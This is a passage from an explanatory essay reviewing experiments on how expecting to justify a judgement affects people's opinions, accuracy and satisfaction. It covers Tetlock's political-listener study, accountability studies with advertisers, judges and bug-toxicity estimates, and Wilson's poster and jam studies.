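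People who expected an unknown listener showed little sign of avoiding trouble the easier way, by giving ratings near 4, the middle of the scale. Their average attitude was 4.68, compared with 4.80 for people with no listener. The averages therefore give little support to the researchers' suggestion that people in this situation settle on "balanced, middle-ground policy stands". The unknown listener seems to have affected people's arguments more than their conclusions.

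By contrast, people who knew the listener's views wrote texts only slightly more complex than those of people with no listener, but their attitudes shifted. The average attitude score was 5.49 for those expecting a liberal and 4.37 for those expecting a conservative. These were statistically significant shifts of 0.69 and 0.43 points in opposite directions.

The shift disappeared among people who rated the policies first, although they had the same information about their partners and knew they would have to justify their ratings. Those expecting a liberal averaged 4.71 and those expecting a conservative averaged 4.67.

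The researchers had not expected this. If agreeing with the listener were an automatic shortcut, people should have done it in both halves of the experiment. The article's abstract describes the results as supporting all three predictions, but the prediction about a low-effort response failed. In their discussion, Tetlock and colleagues accept that people did not shift automatically. They attribute the shift to people's effort to understand their partner's political perspective and include it in their own view.

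### Whether the arguments caused the shift

If people changed their ratings because different arguments came to mind, their lists of thoughts should also differ, and they did. People expecting a liberal listed 1.51 more liberal than conservative thoughts per issue. The gap was 0.97 for people with no listener, 0.75 for those with an unknown listener and 0.56 for those expecting a conservative. The four groups' average attitudes followed the same order.

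The researchers then tested whether the lists could account for the shift. They used a statistical control, which in effect compares people who listed the same numbers of liberal and conservative thoughts but expected different listeners. If the listener affected attitudes only through those numbers, these people should give the same ratings on average. The control reduced the effects of the liberal and conservative listeners, but both remained significant at the 5% level. However, the order of the tasks no longer significantly changed the listener's effect.

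Controlling for people's thoughts reduced the listener's effect on their ratings. This suggests that for many people the thoughts and the rating changed together, as they would in the search route. If the listener had changed only what people reported, controlling for their thoughts would have made little difference.

But controlling for the listed thoughts can't prove that the arguments caused the change, because the researchers randomly assigned only the listeners, not the thoughts. Suppose a participant hears that her partner is liberal and immediately decides to agree with him. She lists thoughts that fit her decision, then gives a rating that fits it too. The list didn't influence the rating, yet controlling for it would still shrink the listener's apparent effect.

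The other half of the experiment shows that a close match between thoughts and ratings is weak evidence of which came first. The number of liberal thoughts correlated with the attitude score at 0.60 when people wrote their thoughts before the rating, and at 0.74 when they wrote them afterwards, too late to influence it. In the second case, the thoughts and the rating presumably both came from opinions people already held, and people may also have chosen thoughts to match the rating they had just given.

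The order of the tasks is better evidence than the control because the researchers assigned it at random. It counts against the idea that participants immediately decided to agree, since they should then have done so whether or not they wrote first. But they may have decided more slowly, because the five minutes of writing also gave them time to imagine an awkward, tape-recorded conversation and decide to avoid it. The experiment had no group that spent five minutes on an unrelated task before rating the policies. Such a group would have separated the effect of the arguments from the effect of the delay.

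The part of the shift that remained after the control is also hard to interpret. Some people may have stated opinions that their own thoughts did not support, which would be preference falsification. Or the counts may have been too crude, since a passing remark and an argument that settles the matter for the writer each count as one thought. If expecting a liberal made people think of better liberal arguments, and not only more of them, the control would miss the improvement. The arguments could then have caused the whole shift, including the part that remained.

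Researchers could test more directly whether the arguments themselves change opinions by giving them to people who expect no conversation. Some could read thoughts that earlier participants had written for a liberal, and others could read thoughts written for a conservative. If the two groups' confidential ratings then differed, this would show that the arguments can move people without an audience, but not how much of the original shift the arguments caused.

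### Writing after taking a stand

People who rated the policies first wrote simpler texts if they expected to defend their ratings. The texts had an average complexity of 1.64 with no listener, 1.39 with an unknown listener, 1.32 with a liberal and 1.47 with a conservative, although the difference between a conservative and no listener was only just significant. Expecting an unknown listener therefore reduced complexity if people had already given their ratings and increased it if they had not.

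People with no listener wrote about equally complex texts before and after giving their ratings, even though the researchers had also expected taking a stand to simplify these people's thoughts. They had based this prediction on people's desire to feel that their opinions are consistent.

Committing to a position in private may still have had some effect. Most participants leaned liberal, and those in the confidential group listed 2.26 liberal thoughts per issue if they wrote them after committing to a position, against 1.75 if they wrote them before. The researchers report this increase as significant for all the groups together, not for the confidential group alone. Perhaps people who answer in private look for further support for their position but don't remove the qualifications.

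Tetlock and colleagues offer two explanations, which they regard as complementary, for why a listener made committed people write more simply. One is that people were preparing a case for the conversation and wanted it to sound solid. The other is that expecting the conversation made people more aware of conflicts among their thoughts, or between their thoughts and what they had done. The discomfort of such conflicts is called cognitive dissonance. The evidence for dissonance has since become less secure, because *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance* cast doubt on one of the theory's standard experiments, in which people write essays against their own opinions.

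In both accounts, people were building a case for a position they had already taken, so researchers should be careful with reasons collected after a ranking. Participants who had already given their ratings would look more single-minded in their texts than those who had not. This experiment did not address whether defending a position changes what people believe weeks later.

### A mostly liberal group

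Participants listed 2.7 times as many liberal thoughts as conservative ones. The researchers think this liberal mood probably made people less willing to move to the right for a conservative listener, which may be why that shift was smaller than the shift to the left for a liberal listener. A sample from a conservative campus might show the opposite imbalance.

The mood also affects the complexity scores. Conservative thoughts were often qualifications in an otherwise liberal text, and qualifications raise the score. This may explain why people expecting a conservative listener wrote thoughts as mixed as those of people with an unknown listener. A liberal looking for something to say to a conservative will produce a mixed list, whether or not she is criticising her own view.

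Liberals facing a conservative were less self-critical than conservatives facing a liberal. The researchers attribute this to the surroundings, where conservatives were used to being outnumbered, rather than to a difference in how liberals and conservatives think. Later work gives this explanation some support. In-Mind's *Are conservatives really simple-minded?* describes studies of over 2,500 people and over 40 topics in which conservatives' thinking was less complex on some topics and liberals' on others, with no consistent difference overall.

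The team also tried to predict how different people would respond, mostly without success. They expected dogmatic people to bolster their views more and criticise themselves less, and socially anxious people to shift more towards the listener's views. Neither prediction held, although socially anxious people did criticise themselves more before committing to a position and, when they expected a conservative listener, defended themselves more afterwards. An organisation that collects rankings therefore couldn't use these questionnaires to identify the people whose answers would change for an audience.

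Self-consciousness about the tape recorder can't explain why a liberal listener had a different effect from an unknown one, or why the order of the tasks mattered, because everyone who expected a conversation expected the recorder. Expecting to justify an opinion also differs from expecting to pass on information. In other experiments, people became more likely to attribute behaviour to a person's character instead of the situation when they expected to describe something to a listener who knew nothing about it, and less likely to do so when they expected to justify a judgement.

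### Advertising staff with different bosses

In the political experiment, the researchers invented the listener. At work, people usually know whom they have to satisfy, and colleagues in the same meeting may have to satisfy different people. Brown (1999) studied this in *Do the Right Thing* with professional staff from several advertising agencies. Account staff, who deal with clients, and research staff tend to have bosses who like numbers and analysis, while creative staff tend to have bosses who value empathy and personal judgement.

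Participants joined a simulated meeting about advertisements. Each person first judged 12 advertisements privately, then received research data about them and predicted how much consumers would like each one. Brown varied how informative the research was and how accountable people expected to be for their predictions. She then used a statistical model to estimate how much weight each person gave to the research and to their own earlier judgement.

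Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone privately rates an advertisement 8 out of 10 and the research suggests 4. If they weigh the two equally, they will predict 6. If they give the research three quarters of the weight, they will predict 5. With 12 advertisements, the model can estimate these weights from how a person's predictions vary with their own ratings and with the research.

In *Do the Right Thing*, accountability led research and account staff to give the research more weight and creative staff to give it less. Brown calls this policy bolstering, in which people favour the way of deciding that their own constituency prefers. She points out that accountability may therefore make it harder for a mixed group to agree.

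This result is a problem for the simplest version of the weighting route, because accountable creative staff relied less on research figures even though these are easy to put into words. The audience apparently affects what counts as a good reason. If one manager on a hiring panel answers to the finance department and another to the design team, their rankings might differ more when each has to explain them.

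Brown could vary accountability but could not assign people to departments, so creative staff may have relied on their own judgement under pressure because they were trained to, or trusted it more, and not because they were thinking of their bosses. The weights also come from the predictions people stated, so an accountable researcher may have privately trusted the figures no more than before. Staff did not respond only to their department's habits, since accountable people gave more weight to their private judgement when the research was uninformative, which is a sensible response to poor data. Accountability also made people more confident in their predictions, regardless of accuracy.

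### The decision maker as a politician

Tetlock compares people who have to justify themselves with politicians who need to keep their constituents' support. He assumes that people almost always have to answer to someone for what they do, and that they want that person's approval. The comparison was partly a response to critics who complained that psychologists studied judgement as if people made up their minds alone.

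In this comparison, conformity and careful thought have the same motive. A person with an unknown listener thinks harder because no safe answer is available, not because accountability makes her care more about the truth. If she finds out what the listener wants, the extra care should disappear. Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of an essay Tetlock published in 1985, describes one of his earlier experiments that found this. People who knew their listener was liberal or conservative moved towards the listener's views and thought no more complexly than usual, while people with an unknown listener kept their positions and thought in more complex ways.

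In the 1989 experiment, though, people who knew their listener's views shifted their own only after they had spent time writing. That makes them seem less like the politician who simply checks the polls and more like one who listens to her constituents' arguments and is partly persuaded by them, which is a less cynical picture than the one Tetlock began with.

One objection is that people may only have been managing impressions, that is, controlling how they appeared to others. The comparison with politicians invites this suspicion, because politicians are known for saying things they don't believe. A text with arguments on both sides makes its writer look thoughtful to almost any partner. Tetlock (1984) interprets low complexity as a sign that people decide by fixed, one-dimensional rules and rely on a few striking pieces of information. But the complexity score is based on what people write,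 and someone who decides by a simple rule can still write arguments for both sides.

The same difficulty arises with real politicians. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that a president's speeches score higher for complexity if they are full of qualifiers such as "however" and "although". He asked whether presidents' language shifts almost immediately, before they have had much chance to learn about the job. Such a quick shift would suggest that they were speaking differently for a new audience rather than thinking differently because of what they had learned.

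The 1989 researchers' best reply is that they promised confidentiality. People had little reason to perform for a partner who would see their ratings but not their thoughts. Yet the same instructions told them that they would soon have to defend their opinions aloud, so they may have used the writing time to rehearse. Notes for a conversation aren't meant to deceive anyone, but a person can write down a point they don't believe because it will go over well. The counts of liberal and conservative thoughts include these points along with the ones people believed.

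A National Academies chapter on intelligence analysts also distinguishes changes in what people say they think from changes in how they think. The political experiment is reasonable evidence of changes in thinking, mainly because people shifted towards the listener only when they had written their thoughts first. It is much weaker evidence of what people would have said if the researchers had cancelled the conversation after the writing and asked for the ratings in confidence.

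## Whether expecting to explain a judgement makes it more accurate

Nobody can score an opinion on capital punishment as right or wrong, so the political experiment could show that a listener changed people's thinking, but not that the change was an improvement. Other researchers have used tasks with a right answer, such as forecasting an event or estimating a quantity, so that they can measure how far each judgement falls from the truth.

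Accountability sometimes improves judgement and sometimes harms it. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) lists experiments in which accountable people gave better calibrated probabilities, meaning events they called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. They also took evidence against their own hypotheses more seriously. But in other experiments, accountable people put more resources into failing projects, fell for plausible but faulty arguments, and let nearly useless details distract them.

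### When accountability helps

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed this literature to find out when accountability improves judgement. They concluded that people are most likely to think carefully and self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will be accountable for it, if they don't know the audience's views, and if they believe the audience has a legitimate interest in how they reached their judgement. It also helps if the audience is well informed and cares about accuracy.

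Someone who knows in advance that she will have to explain a judgement can still change how she reads the evidence, by checking a doubtful figure or looking for what she has missed. If she finds out only after she has committed to a judgement, she puts the same effort into justifying it, which is called defensive bolstering.

When people don't know their audience's views, as in the political experiment, they have no safe answer to copy. Copying a listener whose views are known can still produce an accurate judgement if the listener happens to be right. But that judgement is only as good as the listener's, so asking a second person adds nothing.

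People who sense that an illegitimate audience wants to influence them may assert their views even more vigorously or stop trying, according to a review by Tetlock that Beck quotes in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*. An audience that knows the subject will notice a smooth but empty argument, so the best way to prepare is to find a sound one.

Under process accountability, people expect to be assessed on how they reached a judgement, while under outcome accountability they expect to be assessed on how it turned out. The argument for process accountability is that people control how they weigh evidence but not whether they are lucky. Tetlock and Mellers describe the worry that intelligence analysts who answer for outcomes will stay close to the consensus, or insist that a failed forecast was right but early. People can also manipulate the outcome being measured. Division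 managers at the food company Heinz, who got bonuses only if earnings rose each year, changed the timing of shipments to produce steady growth, at a cost to the firm.

Under process accountability, people can put their effort into looking rigorous, so Tetlock and Mellers take seriously the case for combining it with outcome accountability. Tetlock told Beck in an interview that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

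### Estimating the toxicity of bugs

Hoffmann and colleagues tested process accountability in a task they could score exactly. People saw pictures of bugs and estimated how toxic each one was, from 0 to 50 milligrams per litre. The bugs differed in leg, antenna and wing length and in the number of spots on their backs, and each feature had a value from 0 to 5.

People can learn such a task by working out a rule that gives each feature a weight and adds up the results (cue abstraction), or by remembering earlier bugs and judging a new one by its resemblance to them (exemplar memory). The researchers expected people who had to justify their estimates to turn to rules, because a rule is easier to explain than a resemblance. This is close to the weighting route, in which whatever is easy to put into words gains influence.

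Whether the change would help depended on how the researchers calculated toxicity. If *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the values of the four features, assigned to the letters at random, the formulas were:

- Experiment 1: toxicity = (4*a* + 3*b* + 2*c* + *d* + 2*abc* + *bcd*) / 8.5
- Experiment 2: toxicity = 4*a* + 3*b* + 2*c* + *d*

In Experiment 2, raising *a* by one always adds 4 milligrams, so a rule works well. In Experiment 1, it adds about 0.5 milligrams when *b* and *c* are both 0, and about 6.4 when they are both 5. A rule with a fixed weight for *a* will often be wrong there, and remembering similar bugs works better. The researchers therefore predicted that having to justify judgements would make people less accurate in Experiment 1 and more accurate in Experiment 2.

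Everyone trained on 25 bugs, which they saw ten times each, and learned the correct answer after every estimate. People in the justification group also had to explain 20 of their 250 estimates in writing, but did not know in advance which ones. They had to explain each estimate, without stating the number, so that a stranger who saw the bug and the explanation would arrive at the same estimate. The closer the stranger came, the better the explainer's chance of winning a €50 voucher. Experiment 1 had another group who split 20 of their estimates into the amount each feature contributed, but did not have to justify them to anyone.

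Finally, everyone judged 15 new bugs four times each, with no feedback or explanations. The table gives the typical error in milligrams per litre, with large misses counting for more than small ones. The last column shows the share of people whose estimates best fitted a rule.

| Experiment | Group | People | Error, first round of training | Error, last round | Error, new bugs | Used a rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
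| 1 | Justified estimates | 49 | 10.4 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 49% |
| 1 | Split estimates by feature | 47 | 9.4 | 5.2 | 5.7 | 36% |
| 1 | Neither | 48 | 9.5 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 44% |
| 2 | Justified estimates | 55 | 9.8 | 5.3 | 6.2 | 78% |
| 2 | Neither | 55 | 8.9 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 87% |

Contrary to both predictions, people learned the task about equally well in every group, and justification did not push them towards rules. The researchers measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. For the new bugs in Experiment 1, the data were about 5.6 times as probable if the groups did not differ as if they did. In Experiment 2, the data were about 11 times as probable if justification made no difference as if it improved accuracy.

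The experiments are strong evidence against a benefit but weaker evidence against a small harm. At every stage in the table, the justification group made slightly larger errors than the group that did neither, and a test for a difference in either direction during training in Experiment 2 was inconclusive.

Justifying an estimate did make people less sure of it. Right afterwards, they expected their error to be roughly a fifth to a quarter of a standard deviation larger than on other trials, but this doubt did not carry over to the next bug.

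Judges who scored a sample of the explanations found that only 70% in Experiment 1 and 56% in Experiment 2 gave any reason. The rest merely described the bug. Few mentioned how important a feature was. People who wrote better explanations were no more accurate. The explanations also revealed little about which strategy their writers used. People whose estimates fitted the memory strategy referred to earlier bugs 7.7% of the time, compared with 6.4% for people who used a rule.

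### Why the bug experiments may have found so little

The experiments appeared to meet most of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. Participants knew beforehand that they would have to explain themselves, they did not know the reader's opinion about bugs, and they were asked how they had reached their estimate. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that writing 20 explanations for an absent stranger may still have created too little social pressure, and that an interview might have created more. Everyone also earned points for accurate estimates, so the comparison group already had a reason to try hard.

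The difference may also come from the comparison made in earlier research. De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga found in 2011 that process accountability improved accuracy in tasks suited to rules, but they compared it with outcome accountability rather than with no accountability. If people who expect their results to be assessed do worse than usual, people who expect to explain their reasoning will look better by comparison, even if that expectation doesn't help them. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest this explanation and cite a few other studies in which process accountability was no better than none.

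Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, combined nine experiments that compared the two kinds of accountability, with a reported 1,080 participants in total. The average difference was 0.09 standard deviations in favour of outcome accountability. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.21 in favour of outcome accountability to 0.03 in favour of process accountability. The average is close to zero, but it is not very informative because the individual results differed so much. The team estimated that 96% of the variation between results was beyond what chance would produce. Despite this variation, the interval is about as narrow as a single experiment with 1,080 people would give, so it probably understates the uncertainty.

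The team then divided the experiments by how complex the task was. Performance was 0.48 standard deviations better under outcome accountability in the six experiments with complex tasks, and 0.96 better under process accountability in the three with simple tasks. The team suggests that attending to one's own reasoning takes mental effort, which people can spare on a simple task but not on a hard one. This is plausible, but only three experiments used simple tasks, and the results still varied widely within each group. The experiments also measured performance in very different ways, including the accuracy of forecasts, the number of ideas people produced and the costs they incurred in a negotiation.

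The data also have problems. The team rated the quality of the experiments as moderate and left out an eighth study because it lacked the necessary figures. The participant numbers listed for the nine experiments add up to 1,362 rather than 1,080, and one entry repeats the group sizes of a different study. These problems don't reverse the main finding that neither kind of accountability is reliably better, but the split by complexity should be tested in new experiments before anyone relies on it.

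### Regulators, lawyers and judges

Most of this research used students, but Schillemans (2022), in *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes*, tested people who judge cases for a living. He gave them an invented case about a bankrupt semipublic organisation whose chief executive was suspected of mismanagement. They read 18 pieces of evidence, nine pointing towards guilt and nine away from it, in limited time and without taking notes. Then they rated the likelihood of mismanagement from 0 to 100 and justified the rating with everything relevant they could remember.

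Schillemans first tried to make people feel accountable by telling some of a group of 86 students and 77 regulators that others would assess their judgements. Many overlooked the message, and it had no measurable effect. He then recruited 85 judges and other legal professionals and told some of them that they would have to explain themselves face to face to colleagues and professors. Those who expected this meeting correctly recalled more of the evidence and made fewer factual mistakes than the rest, but they were no more likely to weigh the evidence on both sides in a connected argument instead of listing points.

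The accountable group probably did read more carefully, because it made fewer mistakes as well as recalling more. Better recall alone could mean only that people who expect questions write down more of what they remember. Accuracy here means remembering the file correctly. The case had nine pieces of evidence on each side and therefore no correct verdict, so Schillemans could not test whether careful reading led to better verdicts. He also strengthened the warning only after a weaker version had failed, and he tested the stronger one on a different profession, so the result needs repeating.

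Both students and experienced regulators judged the executive more harshly when they read the incriminating evidence last. This bias was, if anything, larger among the regulators, although they made half as many factual mistakes as the students.

Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, used a test that does not depend on knowing the correct verdict. Serving judges in China decided a case, some after seeing information designed to make them dislike the defendant. Dislike should not affect the decision, so a smaller effect counts as an improvement. Judges who had to write their reasons before deciding were significantly less affected than judges who decided without writing reasons first.

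In a second study, making judges wait and deliberate had a similar effect to having them write reasons, so much of the benefit of writing may come from the delay. The political experiment also left this possibility open. In Liu's third study, judges had someone else write their reasons, as some judges do with law clerks, and this strengthened the bias.

A judge who writes her own reasons can still use them to cover a bias. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, found in experiments with Chinese judges that they may use various legal techniques to justify decisions that irrelevant factors had influenced. Writing the reasons first could still reduce the average bias while making the remaining bias harder for a reader to detect.

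People sometimes disagree about what would count as an improvement. In *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, Katz and Zamir (2025) designed four experiments to test whether giving reasons affects people's willingness to depart from a formal legal rule when it conflicts with what seems fair. A judge who follows the rule more closely in such a case applies the law more accurately but reaches a decision that seems less fair.

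### More effort without more accuracy

Extra effort makes a judgement more accurate only if people know how to use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster has to predict a score whose average is 50. One fact in the file is reliable and points to 80. Four others are irrelevant and give no reason to move from 50. A hurried forecaster who uses only the reliable fact predicts 80. A conscientious one who gives all five equal weight predicts (80 + 4 × 50) / 5 = 56, and is less accurate because she gave weight to irrelevant facts. Hoffmann and colleagues cite work by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates in which process accountability made people consider irrelevant information more often.

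Trying harder can also lead people to abandon a method that was working. In experiments by DeCaro and colleagues, filming people while they learned to sort objects into categories made them worse at tasks that depend on combining features without an explicit rule, apparently because they kept testing rules. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest, as one explanation for their own results, that some people lack the insight to improve on their method, however long they think about it.

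### Rankings without an answer key

If a hiring panel only wanted to predict who would sell the most next year, it could check its ranking against the sales figures. But most rankings of people, products or policies also express what someone cares about, which can't be checked this way. In the worked example with candidates A, B and C, the panel member's private order was A, C, B. If expecting the meeting makes her reread B's file and notice a job she had overlooked, she might raise B's score for experience from 8 to 9. With her original weights, B's total rises from 5.9 to 6.2 and passes C's 6.0. Her new order is better founded because it counts the job she had missed, which anyone can confirm in the file.

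If the meeting instead makes her swap her weights for experience and manner, B ranks first, and no one can tell from the file whether that was a mistake. Researchers can use experts' opinions in place of an answer key, as one team did with jam, but an expert who is right about jam can still be wrong about what a particular person enjoys. In the second bug experiment, feedback after every estimate could teach people that one feature mattered four times as much as another. The panel member can't learn her weights this way, because no one else knows how much a good listener should matter to her.

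## Private reasons for liking posters and jams

When a ranking has no correct answer, researchers can still ask people later whether they are happy with what they chose. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) did this with posters in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*. They also took care to remove the audience, so their experiment tests whether reasons can change a ranking when nobody will hear them.

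### Choosing a poster unobserved

Forty-three women at the University of Virginia took part, one at a time. Each sat about three metres from five posters. Two were reproductions of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, which had scored well in an earlier test. The other three, a cartoon of animals in a hot-air balloon and two captioned photographs of cats, were humorous and had scored much worse.

The researchers randomly chose half of the students to write down why they liked or disliked each poster. They told these students that writing would help them organise their thoughts and that they would not have to hand in their answers. The other half, the controls, wrote about why they had chosen their university and their main subject. Unlike in the political experiment, the delay alone can't explain a difference between the groups, because both spent time writing reasons.

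When the experimenter came back, she picked up the sheets about the posters, said she would not need them and put them in a rubbish bin. She left the room while the students rated each poster from 1 to 9 and put their ratings through a slot in a covered box. Afterwards she surprised them by saying they could take a poster home. She left again while they chose from bins of rolled-up posters with only the blank side showing. The researchers worked out which poster each student had taken by counting those left.

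| Poster | Average rating, controls | Average rating, reasons group | Chosen by controls | Chosen by reasons group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monet | 7.48 | 6.59 | 62% | 41% |
| Van Gogh | 6.62 | 5.50 | 33% | 23% |
| Balloon cartoon | 3.88 | 6.17 | 0% | 9% |
| Cat, "Gimme a Break" | 4.00 | 5.39 | 0% | 18% |
| Cat, "One Step at a Time" | 3.76 | 4.83 | 5% | 9% |

The Monet came first in both groups, but the balloon cartoon rose from fourth place to second, ahead of the Van Gogh. Of the 21 controls, 20 took an art poster (95%), compared with 14 of the 22 students who had written reasons (64%).

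The difference in choices is statistically significant but fragile. If one more control had taken a cat, the same test would have missed the usual 5% threshold. The ratings are better evidence, since every student rated all the posters and the shift towards the humorous ones was significant at the 1% level. (The ratings of the humorous posters leave out the first eight students, who saw a slightly different set.)

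### Why the cats gained

Wilson and colleagues explain the shift with the example of a person who likes a Monet painting of a haystack on sight but can't say why. Asked for reasons, she gives ones that are easy to put into words, such as that some of the colours are unpleasant and that a haystack is a dull subject. These had little to do with her first reaction, but they sound plausible, so she takes them seriously and likes the painting less. This is the weighting route, with no audience involved. The explanation builds on Nisbett and Wilson's argument that people often explain their reactions by what seems plausible.

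The researchers later read the sheets, though the students had no reason to expect it. On average, students gave 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it, compared with 1.59 and 1.20 for each art poster. Yet the controls overwhelmingly preferred the art, so these reasons probably don't reflect what normally drives such students' tastes. An assistant also scored how favourable each student's reasons were to each poster. The scores closely matched the student's later ratings, with an average correlation of 0.93, and had a correlation of 0.58 with her choice of poster to take home.

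As in the political experiment, a close match can't show that the reasons came first. The comparison with the controls does show that writing about the posters changed the ratings, but not whether explaining was necessary or any close attention to the posters would have had the same effect. Wilson and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people who focused on their feelings, without trying to explain them, did not change their attitudes in this way.

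Writing might also have made the students' preferences more erratic without favouring any kind of poster. Students would still have had strong likes and dislikes, but for different posters, so the averages would have moved closer together, as they do in the table. The researchers checked whether each student in the reasons group gave the posters more similar ratings, and found no significant difference. This is some evidence against indifference, but the students' preferences could still have become more erratic. The surplus of favourable reasons for the humorous posters is better evidence that writing pushed the students in a particular direction.

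### Three weeks later

At the end of the semester, a second experimenter telephoned the students without knowing which group each had been in. She reached 40 of the 43, on average 25 days after the experiment, although the first eight had waited about six months. She asked whether they still had the poster, whether they had hung it up, whether they would keep it over the summer, how much they liked it and what they would sell it for. To check the first answer, she had them read out the manufacturer's name from the bottom of the poster.

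The students who had written reasons were about half a standard deviation less satisfied. Before choosing, they had rated the posters they took at least as highly as the controls had rated theirs, so they were apparently happy with their choice at first.

Wilson and colleagues think the students forgot their reasons and went back to their usual way of judging pictures. In the hiring example, the panel member would hire B while she gave more weight to the attribute that is easy to defend. Once she went back to her old weights, she would prefer A again and regret her choice, although B had not changed.

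Wilson and colleagues did not ask the students to rate all five posters again, and they acknowledge that the return of the earlier preferences is an inference. The least satisfied students were the six who had written reasons and taken a humorous poster, which fits this inference. But the 14 who had written reasons and taken an art poster were also less satisfied, on average, than the controls who took one, which fits it poorly. If students regretted their posters because their weights had changed and then changed back, those who took an art poster anyway should have had little to regret.

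Some of the 14 may have switched from one painting to the other, or writing reasons may reduce satisfaction in some other way. The subgroups are too small to distinguish these explanations, since only one control student took a humorous poster. The students also sorted themselves into these subgroups by choosing. The overall difference in satisfaction is more trustworthy because the researchers randomly assigned students to the two groups it compares.

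The result also bears on the commitment route. If writing reasons had committed the students to the posters those reasons supported, the students should have stayed attached to those posters, but they became less attached. Perhaps people have to give their reasons to someone else before they feel bound by them, but no group in the experiment did this.

### Students who had taken art courses

The researchers asked 35 of the students how many art courses they had taken, and divided them into a less trained and a more trained half. In the less trained half, writing reasons reversed the order of the two kinds of poster. The art posters averaged 7.39 and the humorous posters 3.63 among controls, compared with 5.56 and 6.08 among students who had written reasons. In the more trained half, the art posters stayed ahead, by 6.25 to 4.17 among controls and 6.50 to 4.97 among students who had written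 reasons. The loss of satisfaction also occurred mostly among the less trained students.

The proposed explanation is that people who know a subject have beliefs about it that mostly agree, so whichever ones come to mind support the same attitude. An untrained person's beliefs are more mixed, so the few that come to mind can easily support the wrong attitude. Of the reasons trained students gave about the art posters, 80% were on the same side, for or against, compared with 65% for untrained students.

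This explanation is plausible, but the result it explains is weak. The researchers divided 35 students into four groups, and neither the test of whether training altered the effect on ratings nor the same test for satisfaction was statistically significant. Training also made no detectable difference to which kind of poster the students took. An earlier study of political attitudes by Wilson, Kraft and Dunn gives the idea some support. In that study, analysing reasons changed the attitudes of people who knew little about politics but not of people who knew a lot. If the idea is right, an experienced interviewer should be able to write down her reasons without much effect on her ranking, but a new panel member should be more careful.

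### Agreement with experts on jams and courses

Two years before the poster study, Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, judged whether private reasons do harm in a different way, by comparing people's preferences with those of experts. In the first of their two studies, 49 students tasted and rated five strawberry jams. Before rating them, some wrote down why they liked or disliked each one.

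The students who wrote reasons agreed much less with trained tasters than the controls did. The rank correlation between the students' ratings and the tasters' was 0.11 in the reasons group and 0.55 among the controls, according to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from a book by the psychologists Newell and Shanks.

For five jams without ties, this correlation equals 1 − *D*/20, where *D* is the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of ranks. A student who matched the experts' ranking except for swapping their first and third jams, and their fourth and fifth, would have *D* = 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 10 and a correlation of 0.5. Swapping only the first and fourth jams gives *D* = 9 + 9 = 18 and a correlation of 0.1. So a student with a correlation like the reasons group's might rank one of the experts' worst jams first.

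Wilson and colleagues acknowledged when they introduced the poster study that experts can't determine what a particular person should enjoy. They measured satisfaction instead, which lets each person judge by her own standard.

The second study had 243 students and a somewhat better standard for judging their choices. The students read detailed information about nine psychology courses, and the "experts" were students who had already taken them. One group wrote reasons for and against taking the courses. Another rated whether each piece of information made them more or less likely to enrol. The controls only read the information. Wilson and Schooler report that both tasks led to choices that agreed less with the former students' opinions than the controls' choices did.

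Writing reasons had a weaker effect than rating every piece of information. According to AcaWiki's *Thinking Too Much*, an online summary of the article, the reasons group did not differ significantly from the controls in their preference for the better courses, but they were less likely to register for them. Wilson and Schooler think rating worked differently, by making the students discriminate less between the courses. Someone who has to consider every detail may give minor ones more weight than she otherwise would. A hiring panel that fills in a long scoring form might change its ranking in this way before anyone has written a reason.

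### Objections to the jam study

Newell and Shanks say that the jam study's conclusions have gained "folkloric status", and that people cite it to show that too much thinking is bad and relying on the unconscious is good. They question the method because most of the students tasted all five jams before explaining any of them. By then the tastes may have faded or blurred together, so the students may have relied on whatever was easiest to remember. In an early version of the study, five students explained each jam right after tasting it, and they agreed more closely with the experts. Newell and Shanks draw no firm conclusion from such a small group.

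The other difficulty is that the students' ratings matched their reasons very closely. The students may have suspected that someone would check the two for consistency, and adjusted their ratings to fit. In that case the effect would be on what they reported, not on how the jam tasted to them.

Both objections apply less to the poster study. The students had the posters in front of them as they wrote, so they didn't have to rely on memory. They also had little reason to try to look consistent, since they had seen their written reasons thrown away and nobody watched them choose. A student might still have wanted to feel consistent. But then she would have taken home a poster she liked less in order to match reasons nobody would read, which is close to what Wilson and colleagues mean by a change of preference.

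Newell and Shanks also ask where the controls' sensible first reactions came from, if not from thinking. This matters because changing the weights does harm only if the earlier weights were good. Wilson and colleagues assume that people left alone usually weigh things well enough to satisfy themselves, but they suggest that examining the reasons behind racial prejudice or a fear of public speaking could do people good. Similarly, if the hiring panel member's liking for how a candidate listened was partly a liking for his accent, having to write a reason might help her notice.

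When people explain why they like some things, such as a can opener, the reasons that come to mind are probably the real ones. Wilson and colleagues expect giving reasons to cause trouble only when the easiest reasons to find conflict with the person's first reaction.

### Ratings that change within the hour

A limited search found no direct replication of the poster study or the jam study, which is a serious gap for results based on 43 and 49 students. The closest related evidence is about how consistent people's ratings are. Nordgren and Dijksterhuis (2009), in *The Devil Is in the Deliberation*, asked people to rate the same objects twice, 40 or 50 minutes apart. Some were told to think hard and find clear reasons for each rating, and others were told to go with their first impression.

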